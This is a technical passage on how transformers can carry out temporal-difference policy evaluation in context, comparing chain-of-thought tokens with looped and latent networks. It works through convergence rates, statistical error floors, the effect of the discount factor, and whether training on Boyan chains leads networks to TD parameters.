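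*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proved that language models with a chain of thought can in principle carry out dynamic programming, which splits a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order, reusing earlier answers. Policy evaluation over a limited number of steps can be done this way. For example, the expected reward over the next ten steps can be calculated from the expected rewards over nine steps. A model could write down one such value per token until it had covered every state and every number of steps.

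All these results are about what some choice of parameters can do. They leave open whether training would find it.

### Loops and hidden states

A looped transformer also performs more serial steps than it has layers, but it passes vectors between rounds without turning them into tokens. Networks that generate continuous thoughts add a new position to the sequence at each step, as token generation does, but fill it with a hidden state. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat both designs as "latent thought" and compare them with chains of ordinary tokens.

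A computation can be represented as a graph in which each node is an intermediate result and the arrows show which results it depends on. A chain of thought writes down one node per token, so the number of steps grows with the size of the graph. A looped network can compute every node at the same depth in one round, so the number of rounds grows only with the graph's depth. But the network has to be wide enough to hold many results at once.

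Evaluating a policy with 1,000 states by 459 Bellman updates would take 459,000 tokens if each token held one value. A sufficiently wide looped network would take 459 rounds, one per update. Xie and colleagues' construction would also take one step per update, because each of its tokens is a vector that holds all the weights. In Xu and Sato's terms, the construction is closer to latent thought than to a chain of words.

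Xu and Sato found a similar difference in trained networks. To multiply a sequence of 64 group elements with 100% accuracy, a looped network needed 6 loops and chain of thought needed 32 steps. When evaluating arithmetic expressions, the looped network reached 99.4% accuracy with 4 loops, while chain of thought reached 82.5% with 64 steps. Chain of thought eventually did better on edit distance, the smallest total weight of edits that turn one string into another. It reached 94.8% after 64 steps, compared with 90.7% for the looped network after 8 loops.

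A loop takes more computation than a token, though, because a looped network recomputes every position in each round, while a network that generates tokens stores its earlier results and computes only the new position. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take comparable time on modern hardware because generating tokens leaves much of the hardware's computing capacity unused.

In *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), Xu and Sato say earlier work had shown that T loops can reproduce T steps of a chain of thought. That holds when the model always picks the most likely token, but language models usually draw tokens at random. Xu and Sato show that this randomness can be useful because it lets a chain of thought run a randomised algorithm, trying many random cases and counting how often something happens. A loop that computes deterministically between output tokens can't do this. In their experiments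 on colouring graphs, the chain of thought sampled valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped network concentrated on a smaller set.

Given the transition probabilities, a model could evaluate a policy by writing out many random trajectories and averaging their discounted rewards. The TD construction instead generates its tokens deterministically from a trajectory it already has.

Several of these comparisons depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved:

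| Result | Source | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed precision and no generated tokens, a transformer of fixed depth stays within AC⁰ | Li and colleagues | Proved |
| A chain that grows in proportion to the input can simulate any finite automaton | Merrill and Sabharwal | Proved |
| With slightly higher precision, a transformer without a chain cannot simulate every finite automaton | Merrill and Sabharwal | TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates |
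| A chain of logarithmic length cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph | Merrill and Sabharwal | Logarithmic memory is not enough for this problem |
| Loops solve problems that chains with equally many steps cannot, when that number is a power of log n | Xu and Sato | Deeper threshold circuits can solve more problems |
| A chain of thought can approximate counts that loops cannot | Xu and Sato | Some counts are easy to approximate with randomness and hard without it |

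For networks with fixed precision, the benefit of a chain can be proved without assuming any conjecture. Composing permutations of five objects lies outside AC⁰, so a transformer of fixed depth cannot do it for inputs of every length. Generating a chain whose length grows in proportion to the input's length makes it possible.

### Does policy evaluation need serial steps?

Policy evaluation is a much easier problem for parallel computers than its usual algorithms suggest. If P is the table of transition probabilities and r the list of rewards, the Bellman equation for all states together is

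(I − γP) v = r

This is a system of linear equations, and fast parallel algorithms for such systems go back to one that László Csanky published in 1976.

Discounting makes an even simpler method possible. The solution is also the sum of a series:

v = r + γPr + γ²P²r + γ³P³r + …

Each Bellman update, starting from zero, adds one term. But it is possible to double the number of terms in every round. Let S_m be the sum of the first 2^m powers of γP, starting with I. The next 2^m powers are the same ones multiplied by (γP)^(2^m), so

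S_{m+1} = (I + γ^(2^m) P^(2^m)) S_m

Starting from S₀ = I, this gives

S_m = (I + γP)(I + γ²P²)(I + γ⁴P⁴) … (I + γ^(2^(m−1)) P^(2^(m−1)))

Each round squares the latest power of γP and multiplies the sum by one more factor. After m rounds, S_m r contains 2^m terms, and the largest error is at most γ^(2^m) times the largest true value.

In the two-state example P² equals P, so the calculation is short. The first three rounds give

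(1.25, 0.25), (1.4375, 0.4375), (1.4961, 0.4961)

Three rounds come almost as close to the true values as 20 generated tokens did. With a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 9 rounds instead of 459 Bellman updates. With 0.999, it takes 13 rounds instead of about 4,600.

The same method speeds up batch TD. Each TD update multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector αb, where b is the average of reward times features over the trajectory. After 2^m updates from zero, the weights are

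(I + M)(I + M²)(I + M⁴) … (I + M^(2^(m−1))) αb

In the example, one round gives (0.8125, 0.0625) and two rounds give (1.1523, 0.2148), the same weights as in tokens 2 and 4. The data do not require TD to take its steps one at a time.

However, each round multiplies whole matrices. For d features, the network has to store d² numbers instead of d, and squaring a matrix in the ordinary way takes d³ multiplications, or a billion per round with 1,000 features. TD avoids the matrix. If each generated token holds d numbers, a chain would also need roughly d tokens per round to hold the d × d matrix.

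The number of rounds depends on the discount factor γ and the required accuracy, but hardly on the number of states. Circuits with majority gates can multiply matrices in constant depth. For a fixed γ and accuracy, approximate policy evaluation is therefore in TC⁰, and the limit on fixed-depth transformers doesn't rule it out. More depth becomes necessary as γ approaches 1, because the number of Bellman updates grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), while the number of squaring rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ).

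Finding the best policy is different. The Bellman equation then includes a choice of action:

v(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

Two updates for a fixed policy combine into one matrix multiplication, which makes repeated squaring work. The maximum over actions prevents this, because the best action in the second update may depend on the result of the first. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy is P-complete. If a fast parallel algorithm existed for it, one would exist for every problem in P, which most researchers consider unlikely.

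If the discount factor and the required accuracy are fixed, a fixed number of updates also gives good estimates of the optimal values. But when the answer has to be exact or the discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, the case for serial steps is much stronger for improving a policy than for evaluating one.

### What tokens add

Generating tokens lets the same network perform as many updates as a problem needs, which a fixed stack of separate layers can't do. Looping the network's layers has the same advantage, but generating tokens also provides memory that grows with the computation. Each token stays in the sequence, so a long chain can look up any earlier result, while a looped network has only the positions it started with unless someone adds blank ones. Tokens also allow random choices during the computation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning on a stored trajectory doesn't need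 growing memory or random choices.

Tokens can also make training easier, because they provide intermediate results to learn from. Huang and colleagues trained their network to produce the correct estimate at every step. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) conjecture that steps inside a loop may be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction, which doesn't provide the correct result for each step. Xu and Sato did train looped networks successfully on small tasks, and for some tasks they gradually increased the difficulty.

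In exchange, loops and hidden states keep intermediate results as vectors, so the model doesn't have to express them in a fixed vocabulary. The model can also work on many results at once and use less of the context.

A network can both iterate its layers and generate tokens. Zhou and Lu prove that a transformer can run its layers L times before generating each token and still simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Compared with an earlier construction without loops, this divides both the number of generated tokens and the context length the network needs by L. The proof assumes that the input is already in the network's memory in the right arrangement, and doesn't count the work of putting it there.

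The combination also hides part of the computation. If the TD network ran its layer four times per token, its first token would hold w₄ and its second w₈. After five tokens, it would have made 20 updates, but 15 of the 20 estimates would never appear in the sequence.

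## How fast do the generated estimates converge, and where do they stop?

Each generated token applies one more batch TD update, so a good estimate takes as many tokens as batch TD needs updates. Xie and colleagues prove that the error falls geometrically with the number of tokens, then levels off at a value that depends on how much data the prompt contains. Their bounds assume that the model has the parameters from the construction and that its tokens hold exact numbers.

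### The update in matrix form

A batch TD correction is linear in the weights, so everything that multiplies w_k fits into one matrix and everything else into one vector:

w_{k+1} = w_k + α (b − A w_k)

A = average of x (x − γx′)ᵀ

b = average of R x

As before, x and x′ are the features of the state the agent left and the state it reached, and R is the reward. (The matrix A has nothing to do with state A in the example.)

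Xie and colleagues write Â and b̂ for the averages over the transitions in the prompt, and A and b for the averages over an endless trajectory, in which each state takes up its long-run share of the time. The difference between these two pairs determines where the estimates stop. For the long-run averages to exist and the starting state to stop mattering, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other and must not cycle through the states with a fixed period.

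The TD fixed point w\* is the solution of A w\* = b. In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, the trajectory A, A, B, B, A happens to have the same averages as an endless one:

```
A = [  0.375  -0.125 ]      b = [ 0.5 ]
    [ -0.125   0.375 ]          [ 0   ]
```

Solving the equation gives (1.5, 0.5), the true values.

Xie and colleagues measure the distance from the fixed point with the mean squared projected Bellman error, or MSPBE. To calculate it, one applies the Bellman update to the estimated values and replaces the result with the closest values that the features can express. The MSPBE is the average squared difference between these new values and the original estimates, where each state counts in proportion to its long-run share of the time. In terms of A and b,

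MSPBE(w) = (Aw − b)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Aw − b), where C = average of x xᵀ

The MSPBE is zero at the TD fixed point and positive everywhere else. In the example, the features can express any pair of values, so the replacement step changes nothing. The Bellman update changes the starting estimates from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The agent spends half its time in each state, so the MSPBE starts at 0.5.

### Why every update shrinks the error

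Let e_k = w_k − w\* be the error after k updates. Subtracting w\* from both sides of the update gives e_{k+1} = e_k − αAe_k, and the squared length of the error becomes

‖e_{k+1}‖² = ‖e_k‖² − 2α e_kᵀAe_k + α²‖Ae_k‖²

The middle term is the progress towards the fixed point. The last term is the cost of overshooting or moving sideways. Two numbers keep them under control:

- μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, which is ½(A + Aᵀ). It guarantees that e_kᵀAe_k is at least μ‖e_k‖². The rest of A produces only sideways movement, which drops out of this term.
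- L is the square of the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, so ‖Ae_k‖² is at most L‖e_k‖².

Together they give

‖e_{k+1}‖² ≤ (1 − 2αμ + α²L) ‖e_k‖²

If α is at most μ/L, then α²L is at most αμ, so the factor in brackets is at most 1 − αμ and the update is a contraction. The step size μ/L also minimizes the factor. Somewhat larger steps often work too, but this argument does not guarantee convergence for steps of 2μ/L or more, and steps that are too large make the estimates diverge.

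The argument needs μ to be positive, which follows from the discount factor. Suppose the estimates are wrong by u(s) in state s. In the long run, the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches have the same distribution, so the errors at the two states have the same average square. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of the two errors can't exceed that average square. The next state's error therefore cancels at most a share γ of the correction, which gives

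μ ≥ (1 − γ) × (smallest eigenvalue of C)

*A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) uses the same argument to show how much progress an average TD step makes.

In the example, A is symmetric with eigenvalues 0.25 and 0.5. So μ = 0.25, L = 0.5² = 0.25, and α = 1 just meets the condition. The smaller eigenvalue belongs to errors that are the same in both states, and the larger one to errors of equal size and opposite sign. Each update multiplies a shared error by 0.75 and an opposite error by 0.5. Splitting the starting error into these two parts gives a formula for every token:

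w_k = (1.5, 0.5) − 0.75^k (1, 1) − 0.5^(k+1) (1, −1)

After ten tokens, nearly all the remaining error is shared by the value estimates. TD corrects a shared error slowly because it compares each estimate with another that is wrong in the same direction. If both estimates are too low by 1, the average TD error is only 1 − γ.

The general bound is looser than this. It guarantees only that each token multiplies the squared distance by at most 0.75, while even the slowest-shrinking part of the squared distance is multiplied by 0.75², or about 0.56.

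### When the transition probabilities are known

Xie and colleagues start with an ideal case in which the prompt writer knows the transition probabilities. The prompt has one column per state instead of one per transition, and each column holds the average features over all possible next states instead of the features of a single next state. They multiply the state's features, these averages and the reward by the square root of the state's long-run share of visits. The layer multiplies two quantities from each column, so each product is weighted by the share itself.

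With this prompt, the tokens follow the update with the exact A and b. The layer divides by the number of columns, so the step size becomes η = α/m for m states. Proposition 1 of the paper says that if η is at most μ/L, then

MSPBE(w_k) ≤ c (1 − ημ)^k MSPBE(w₀)

The constant c appears because the contraction applies to the distance between weights, and the MSPBE gives some directions more importance than others. In the example, c is 4.

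To bring the MSPBE below a target ε, it is enough to generate

k ≥ (1/(ημ)) log(c × MSPBE(w₀)/ε)

tokens. This number grows only with log(1/ε), so each further tenfold reduction takes the same number of tokens. In the example with η = 1, the formula says that 24 tokens are enough for a hundredfold reduction. The actual number is 7.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang had earlier proved that, for the network that performs one update per layer, the output approaches the true value as the number of layers goes to infinity. Their prompt also contained averages over the next states, and every state had its own feature. Proposition 1 adds a rate of convergence, which their theorem lacks, and also covers features that states share.

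### What one trajectory reveals

Usually the prompt contains only a trajectory, and the tokens follow the averages Â and b̂. The prompt determines every later token, and randomness affects them only through these two averages, so it is enough to show that Â is close to A and b̂ is close to b.

Online TD, which uses each transition once as it arrives, is harder to analyse because its current weights and the next transition both depend on recent transitions. To get a bound for data from a single trajectory, Bhandari and colleagues had to modify the algorithm to scale the weights back whenever they grow too large. With a constant step size, their bound also never falls below a level proportional to the step size, because each new transition keeps changing the weights. Batch TD averages over the whole trajectory before each update and settles at a single point.

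Each transition starts where the last one ended, so standard results for independent samples don't show how quickly the averages approach their long-run values. Suppose the agent in the example stayed in its current state with probability 0.9, whether that state was A or B. The trajectory would then consist of long runs of each state, and 900 transitions would estimate the share of time spent in A only about as precisely as 100 independent observations.

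Xie and colleagues deal with this dependence in three steps, starting with the effect of the initial state. They introduce a second trajectory whose first state is drawn from the long-run shares, and they couple the two, constructing them so that they tend to meet and then stay together. The probability that they are still apart after t steps falls geometrically with t. An unusual starting state therefore affects only a short stretch at the beginning, and with high probability it shifts the averages by at most order log(n)/n.

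The next step is to cut the trajectory into blocks of m consecutive transitions and treat the even-numbered and odd-numbered blocks separately. Successive even-numbered blocks are separated by a whole block, so they are almost independent. Berbee's lemma, in the form used in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2024), provides independent blocks, each with the same distribution as its real counterpart. Each differs from that counterpart with probability at most the mixing coefficient, which measures the dependence left across the gap. This coefficient falls geometrically as the gap grows, so a block length proportional to log(n/δ), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure, makes it unlikely that any block differs. *Improved High-Probability Bounds for the Temporal Difference Learning Algorithm via Exponential Stability*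 (Samsonov et al., 2023) uses the same lemma to analyze online TD.

For independent blocks, Xie and colleagues can use the matrix Bernstein inequality from Tropp's *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010). Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be independent random matrices with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, each with average zero and norm at most R. Then

Pr(‖Σ Zᵢ‖ ≥ t) ≤ (d₁ + d₂) exp(−(t²/2) / (σ² + Rt/3))

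where σ² measures their total variance. Apart from the factor d₁ + d₂, this is the bound for a sum of ordinary bounded random numbers. Large deviations are exponentially unlikely in both cases.

The three steps together show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both ‖Â − A‖ and ‖b̂ − b‖ are at most a constant times

√((d + log(4/δ)) / n_eff)

where n_eff is n/(2m), rounded down. This effective sample size counts one observation for every two blocks. The block length grows only with the logarithm of n, so n_eff is almost proportional to n. Sticky processes need longer blocks and have a smaller n_eff. Bhandari and colleagues interpret their own bounds similarly: a stretch of trajectory about as long as the mixing time, which is how long the process takes to forget its starting state, is worth roughly one independent observation.

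### A shrinking term and a floor

Using the estimated averages adds an extra term to the error:

e_{k+1} = (I − αA) e_k + α [(b̂ − b) − (Â − A) w_k]

The first part contracts as before. The second part is a small perturbation that does not disappear as the estimate improves. Near the fixed point, the contraction has little error left to remove, and eventually it removes only as much as the perturbation adds.

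Theorem 2 of the paper turns this into a bound. If α is at most μ/L and n_eff is at least a constant times d + log(4/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k,

MSPBE(w_k) ≤ c [(1 − αμ/2)^k MSPBE(w₀) + ε²]

where c is a new constant and ε² is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, up to logarithmic factors. The MSPBE here uses the true long-run averages, so it measures real accuracy and not only how well the estimate fits the prompt. The first term shrinks with every token. The second is the statistical floor, which only a longer context can lower. The rate is αμ/2 instead of αμ because the proof uses up half of the contraction to absorb the error in Â.

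Once the chain has

k ≥ (2/(αμ)) log(MSPBE(w₀)/ε²)

tokens, the shrinking term is no larger than the floor, and further tokens can improve the bound by at most a factor of two. The floor is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the useful length of a chain grows with the logarithm of the context length.

The original example has no floor because its trajectory matches the true averages exactly. Suppose the agent had gone through A, B, B, B, A instead. This trajectory also has four transitions, but three of them leave B, and two of those three lead back to B. Its averages are

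```
Â = [  0.25   -0.125 ]      b̂ = [ 0.25 ]
    [ -0.125   0.5   ]          [ 0    ]
```

and the tokens converge to 8/7 and 2/7, or about (1.143, 0.286).

| Tokens | Weights from A, A, B, B, A | MSPBE | Weights from A, B, B, B, A | MSPBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 5 | (1.247, 0.278) | 0.014 | (0.785, 0.141) | 0.104 |
| 10 | (1.443, 0.444) | 0.0008 | (1.025, 0.237) | 0.045 |
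| 20 | (1.497, 0.497) | 0.000003 | (1.130, 0.280) | 0.027 |
| 40 | (1.500, 0.500) | below 10⁻¹⁰ | (1.143, 0.286) | 0.026 |

On the second trajectory, going from 20 tokens to 40 hardly changes the error. The prompt contains no sign of the problem, because the average TD correction over these four transitions is zero at (1.143, 0.286). The tokens stop changing in both cases, so convergence is no evidence that they are right.

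Longer trajectories lower the floor. At the true values, each TD error in this process is 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. From the variance of the average correction, the floor averages about 1/(8n) for long random trajectories, where n is the number of transitions. With 100 transitions the floor is about 0.00125, and the shrinking term reaches it after about 9 tokens. With 10,000 transitions the floor is a hundred times lower and takes about 17 tokens to reach, so the extra data makes only about eight more tokens worthwhile.

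The constants in Theorem 2 are far too large to predict numbers like these. For the two-state example with δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof put the required n_eff in the hundreds of thousands, while the prompts in Xie and colleagues' experiments have 30 transitions. The theorem is useful for showing how the error scales, and its main prediction, that the error falls geometrically to a floor near 1/n, agrees with the example. The published experiments don't test this prediction, because they show which parameters the network learned but don't measure how the error changes with the number of tokens or the length of the context.

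A better algorithm could not remove the floor. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation*, proved a lower bound for every method that estimates values from independent transitions. For any such method there is a process on which it needs on the order of

d / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

transitions to get within ε of the values at the TD fixed point with reasonable probability. Here ε is the root-mean-square error over states. Turned around, this means that the squared error for a given amount of data is at least of order d/n, the same dependence on d and n as in Theorem 2. Xie and colleagues arrive at the d in their floor less directly. The Bernstein inequality gives them log d, which they replace with the larger d to simplify the bound, and their constants may also depend on d through the features.

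### Discount factors close to one

All these guarantees weaken as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The lower bound on μ is proportional to 1 − γ, while L generally does not shrink, so the largest step size the theorem allows, μ/L, can shrink in proportion to 1 − γ. The rate of convergence is the step size times μ, so it can shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)². The bound on the number of tokens needed then grows like 1/(1 − γ)².

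Bhandari and colleagues found the same dependence for an idealised version of TD that uses the exact long-run averages. With a step size of (1 − γ)/4, their bound on the squared distance after T updates shrinks like

exp(−(1 − γ)² ω T / 4)

where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of C.

Exact Bellman iteration is faster, since its number of updates grows only like 1/(1 − γ). For the two-state process, μ is (1 − γ)/2 and L stays at 0.25, so the largest allowed step size is 2(1 − γ). The table shows how many updates each method needs, using the exact averages, to reduce the part of the error that shrinks slowest a hundredfold.

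| Discount factor | Largest allowed α | TD with that α | TD with α = 1 | Bellman iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 459 | 90 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 46,050 | 919 | 459 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of updates by about 100 at the step size the proof allows, but only by about 10 if α stays at 1. The quadratic growth comes from the small steps that the proof requires, which TD itself does not need in this example. With α = 2, the TD update here is identical to the Bellman update.

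The same is true whenever each state has its own feature. If d(s) is the share of transitions that leave state s, the TD update can be written as

new estimate = (1 − αd(s)) × old estimate + αd(s) × Bellman update

As long as αd(s) is at most 1 for every state, each update gives a weighted average of the old estimate and the result of a Bellman update. It then multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − α d_min (1 − γ), where d_min is the smallest share d(s). For a fixed α, the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy grows like 1/(1 − γ), as it does for Bellman iteration.

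This formula also shows why TD is slower than Bellman iteration when there are many states. With 1,000 equally common states, γ = 0.5 and α = 1, each TD update moves an estimate a thousandth of the way to its Bellman update. If all the estimates start with the same error, reducing it a hundredfold takes about 9,200 tokens, compared with 7 Bellman updates. A larger α would speed up TD, but in the construction α is part of the network's parameters, and a value that suits 1,000 states could make the estimates diverge in a process with two states.

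No method of this kind can avoid growth like 1/(1 − γ) in the worst case. Li, Lan and Pananjady (2021), in *Accelerated and instance-optimal policy evaluation with linear function approximation*, studied all methods whose estimates are combinations of the starting point and the TD corrections calculated so far. For any γ above ½ they constructed a process with many states in which the squared error after k steps is still at least

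½ (2γ − 1)^(2k)

times its starting value. With γ = 0.99, a hundredfold reduction in the error takes at least 211 steps in such a process. Repeated squaring gets around this bound because it multiplies whole matrices, so it is not a method of this kind.

Li, Lan and Pananjady also analysed a version of TD with reduced noise, and their bound again grew like 1/(1 − γ)². They removed the extra factor by adding a term to each update for how much the correction had changed since the previous step. This allows a step size that does not shrink as γ approaches 1. Computing this term in a chain of tokens would require the previous correction, which the layer built by Xie and colleagues cannot pick out, for the same reason it cannot add momentum.

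A discount factor close to 1 also raises the floor. The constant in front of ε² in Theorem 2 contains 1/μ² and the squared size of w\*, both of which can grow as γ approaches 1. The minimum n_eff also grows with 1/μ². In the lower bound by Li, Wu and colleagues, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data needed by 1,000.

### The fixed point and the true values

A value estimate can converge to the TD fixed point and still be inaccurate. Li, Lan and Pananjady split the total error of an estimate into parts that come from the features, the limited number of steps and the noise in the data. Generating more tokens reduces only the error from the limited number of steps.

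Even the distance to the fixed point can be larger than the MSPBE suggests. The Bellman update followed by projection brings any two sets of values closer by a factor of at least γ, when errors count according to the long-run shares. It follows that the root-mean-square distance from the values at the fixed point is at most

√MSPBE / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the values can be wrong by 1 on average even when the MSPBE is 0.0001. For the trajectory A, B, B, B, A, the formula gives a maximum distance of 0.32, and the actual distance is 0.29.

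The fixed point may also be far from the true values if the features are poor. When A and B share a single feature and TD gives both the value 1, the MSPBE is zero, but each value is wrong by 0.5. No other weights would do better in this case, since 1 is the average of the two true values.

TD does not always find the best values the features allow. Suppose the single feature is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the estimate for B must be twice the estimate for A. The closest possible estimates to the true values are (0.5, 1), with a root-mean-square error of 0.79. TD converges to about (0.36, 0.73), with an error of 0.82. Bhandari and colleagues cite a general bound that the error at the TD fixed point is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error the features allow. This factor is 1.15 for γ = 0.5 and about 7 for γ = 0.99.

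## Does training lead a network to this procedure?

The error bounds for generated tokens assume parameters that Xie and colleagues worked out by hand. A trained network starts with random parameters, and the construction gives no reason to expect training to turn them into ones that compute a TD update. Training does produce such parameters in experiments with small networks, but not everything observed in those experiments has been proved.

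The statement that training leads to TD could mean any of four things:

- Some choice of parameters carries out TD.
- Those parameters minimise a training loss.
- Training arrives at them from some starting point.
- Training arrives at them from a realistic starting point, such as small random numbers.

Suitable parameters are known to exist for each of these networks, but training may stall before it reaches any minimiser of the loss, and a proof that it reaches one may cover only starting points that nobody would use in practice. The table shows what else has been established for each network.

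| Work | Procedure | What the proof covers | Where training ended in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TD, one update per layer | Average training steps never leave a certain set of parameters | At TD, from a random start |
| Wang, Chandra and Zhang | TD, looped layers | The TD parameters minimise a loss as the number of loops grows | At TD, from a random start |
| Xie and colleagues | TD, generated tokens | The TD parameters minimise a loss as the number of tokens grows | At TD, from a random start |
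| Huang and colleagues | Gradient descent, generated tokens | Training arrives from a special start | At gradient descent, from a random start |
| Liang and Lai | One SARSA or actor-critic update | Training arrives from a start close to the target | At the target, from random values in the blocks that matter |

### Learning at two levels

These experiments involve two kinds of learning. Generating tokens changes only the weights w, while training changes the network's parameters θ, which are all the trainable entries of P and Q.

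In the policy evaluation experiments, training usually relies on TD as well. If v̂(s) is the network's estimate for state s, each training step is

θ ← θ + β (R + γ v̂(s′) − v̂(s)) ∇v̂(s)

Here β is the step size of training, and ∇v̂(s) lists how much the estimate changes with each parameter. If the estimate were x(s)·w and w were the only parameters, ∇v̂(s) would be the features x(s), and the rule would be the ordinary TD update.

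This training corrects only the network's value estimates. It includes no sequence of TD estimates for the network to copy, and a network that found good values another way would do just as well. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of training reinforcement pretraining. In supervised pretraining, by contrast, the network learns to imitate an existing algorithm, so it is less surprising when it behaves like one.

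### A loss that the TD parameters minimise

Xie and colleagues prove their result for a loss they call the empirical update norm. To compute it, take the estimate w_k that the network generates after k tokens. For each transition in the prompt, multiply its TD error under w_k by the gradient of the value estimate with respect to θ. Then average these products over the trajectory:

Δ_k(θ) = (1/n) Σ δ_{k,j} ∇v̂_k(S_j), summed over j = 0, …, n − 1

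The loss is the length of this vector, averaged over all training trajectories. It measures how far TD training would move the parameters if it used the transitions in the prompt. A loss of zero means that TD training would not change the parameters.

The estimates are linear in w_k, so the vector splits into two factors:

Δ_k = G_k (b̂ − Â w_k)

G_k contains the derivatives of w_k with respect to the network's parameters. The other factor is the average TD correction, which shrinks geometrically with k when the network has the constructed parameters.

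The proof also requires G_k to stay bounded. A small change in the parameters disturbs every update, but each update is a contraction, so it shrinks the effect of earlier disturbances. Even over a long chain, their total effect is no larger than the sum of a geometric series. The product of the two factors therefore goes to zero.

This gives Theorem 3 of the paper. If the step size α is at most μ/(8L) and every trajectory is long enough, then with high probability the loss at the constructed parameters tends to zero as the number of tokens grows. The loss is a length and cannot be negative, so these parameters are a global minimiser in the limit.

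They are not the only one, since the theorem holds for every α up to μ/(8L). A process with one state shows how little the loss depends on the step size. Let the feature and the reward both be 1 and let γ be 0.5. If α is the only trainable parameter, the loss after k tokens is

k |1 − α/2|^(2k−1)

This goes to zero for any α between 0 and 4. After 16 tokens it is 0.002 for α = 0.5 and less than 10⁻⁸ for α = 1. Once the chain is long enough to converge, the loss is nearly the same for all workable step sizes.

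The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches any of these parameters. TD training doesn't follow the gradient of the empirical update norm. Training could stay at a point where the average update is zero, but it might also move away after a small disturbance.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang had proved a similar result for looped transformers in 2025. Their loss is the length of the average update over all tasks, and they use the idealised prompt from their convergence proof. With the TD parameters, the expected TD error after L loops is at most γ^L times the largest reward. Their bound on the gradient grows in proportion to L², but γ^L shrinks faster than that, so the loss goes to zero as L increases.

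This requires many loops. With γ = 0.9, the factor γ^L × L(L + 1)/2 in their bound is about 20 after 30 loops and falls below 1 only after 76. Their experiments used 30 loops, so the limit is weak evidence about the networks they trained.

### Experiments on Boyan chains

Xie and colleagues tested their network on random versions of Boyan's chain, a small Markov process that Justin Boyan used in 1999 to study a variant of TD. Their version has ten states in a row. From each of the first eight, the agent moves one or two states ahead, with probabilities that differ from state to state. The ninth state leads to the tenth, and from the tenth the agent jumps to a random state. Each chain has its own transition probabilities, rewards between −1 and 1, and three random features per state. With three features for ten states, linear estimates generally can't match the true values, so the TD fixed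 point is the natural target.

Training used up to 5,000 of these chains, with a context of 30 transitions and a discount factor of 0.9. For every parameter update, the network generated 16 tokens with the same P and Q. With three features, each matrix has ten rows and ten columns, so the network had 200 trainable numbers, and none of them was fixed at zero.

Xie and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds. On average, the blocks that the construction requires grew during training, while all other entries stayed small. Some runs ended with the signs of both P and Q reversed, which doesn't change the layer's output because the layer multiplies the two matrices together. Together, the runs took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

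These results support the claim that training reaches TD from a realistic start, but the experiment differs from the theorem in several ways:

| | Theorem 3 | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Empirical update norm | Squared TD error, with the target held constant |
| Tasks | Trajectories from one process | Up to 5,000 different processes |
| Trainable numbers (three features) | 27, all in the three blocks that matter | 200 |
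| Generated tokens | Tending to infinity | 16 |

The theorem shows that the parameters training found are also optimal for a related loss, under conditions that are easier in some respects and harder in others, so it doesn't explain the experiment.

Two details of the experiment limit the conclusions we can draw. Xie and colleagues divided each matrix by its largest entry before plotting it, so the plots show which blocks are active but not the step size the network learned. They also stopped training once the network's values had stayed close to the batch TD solution for 300 chains. The network never received that solution as a target, but the stopping rule makes a good match at the end of training more likely.

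Wang and colleagues ran the earlier version of this experiment, with one update per layer. Their network had three layers with shared parameters, and they trained it on 4,000 Boyan chains with four features per state. The matrices, averaged over 30 seeds, again came close to the TD pattern. The two extra blocks in Q that would turn TD into the residual gradient method stayed near zero.

When the network had only one layer, training produced the simpler solution that ignores the next state's features. Wang and colleagues also reported that TD emerged in networks without shared parameters, in networks with softmax attention, and on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

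In all of these experiments, TD was both the training method and the procedure that emerged, so the network might have copied its training rule. Wang, Chandra and Zhang checked this by training some of their looped networks with Monte Carlo returns instead, using the discounted sum of the rewards over the next 200 steps as the target. Over 20 trials of 20,000 tasks each, both kinds of training produced the same TD parameters, with similar patterns of noise.

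### Why the tasks have to vary

The trained network did not implement TD when Wang and colleagues kept either the starting and transition probabilities or the features the same for every task.

One possible reason is that a network can store a process it sees repeatedly in its parameters. In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, the next state is A or B with equal probability, so the discounted average estimate for the next state is always 0.25 (w_A + w_B). A suitable Q can compute this from the newest token alone and give each transition the score

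R + 0.25 (w_A + w_B) − x·w

This score doesn't depend on which state actually came next. On the trajectory A, A, B, B, A, the network would generate the same tokens as TD. On the less representative trajectory A, B, B, B, A, TD converges to about 1.14 and 0.29, while this network converges to the true values, 1.5 and 0.5, because it has the correct transition probabilities built in.

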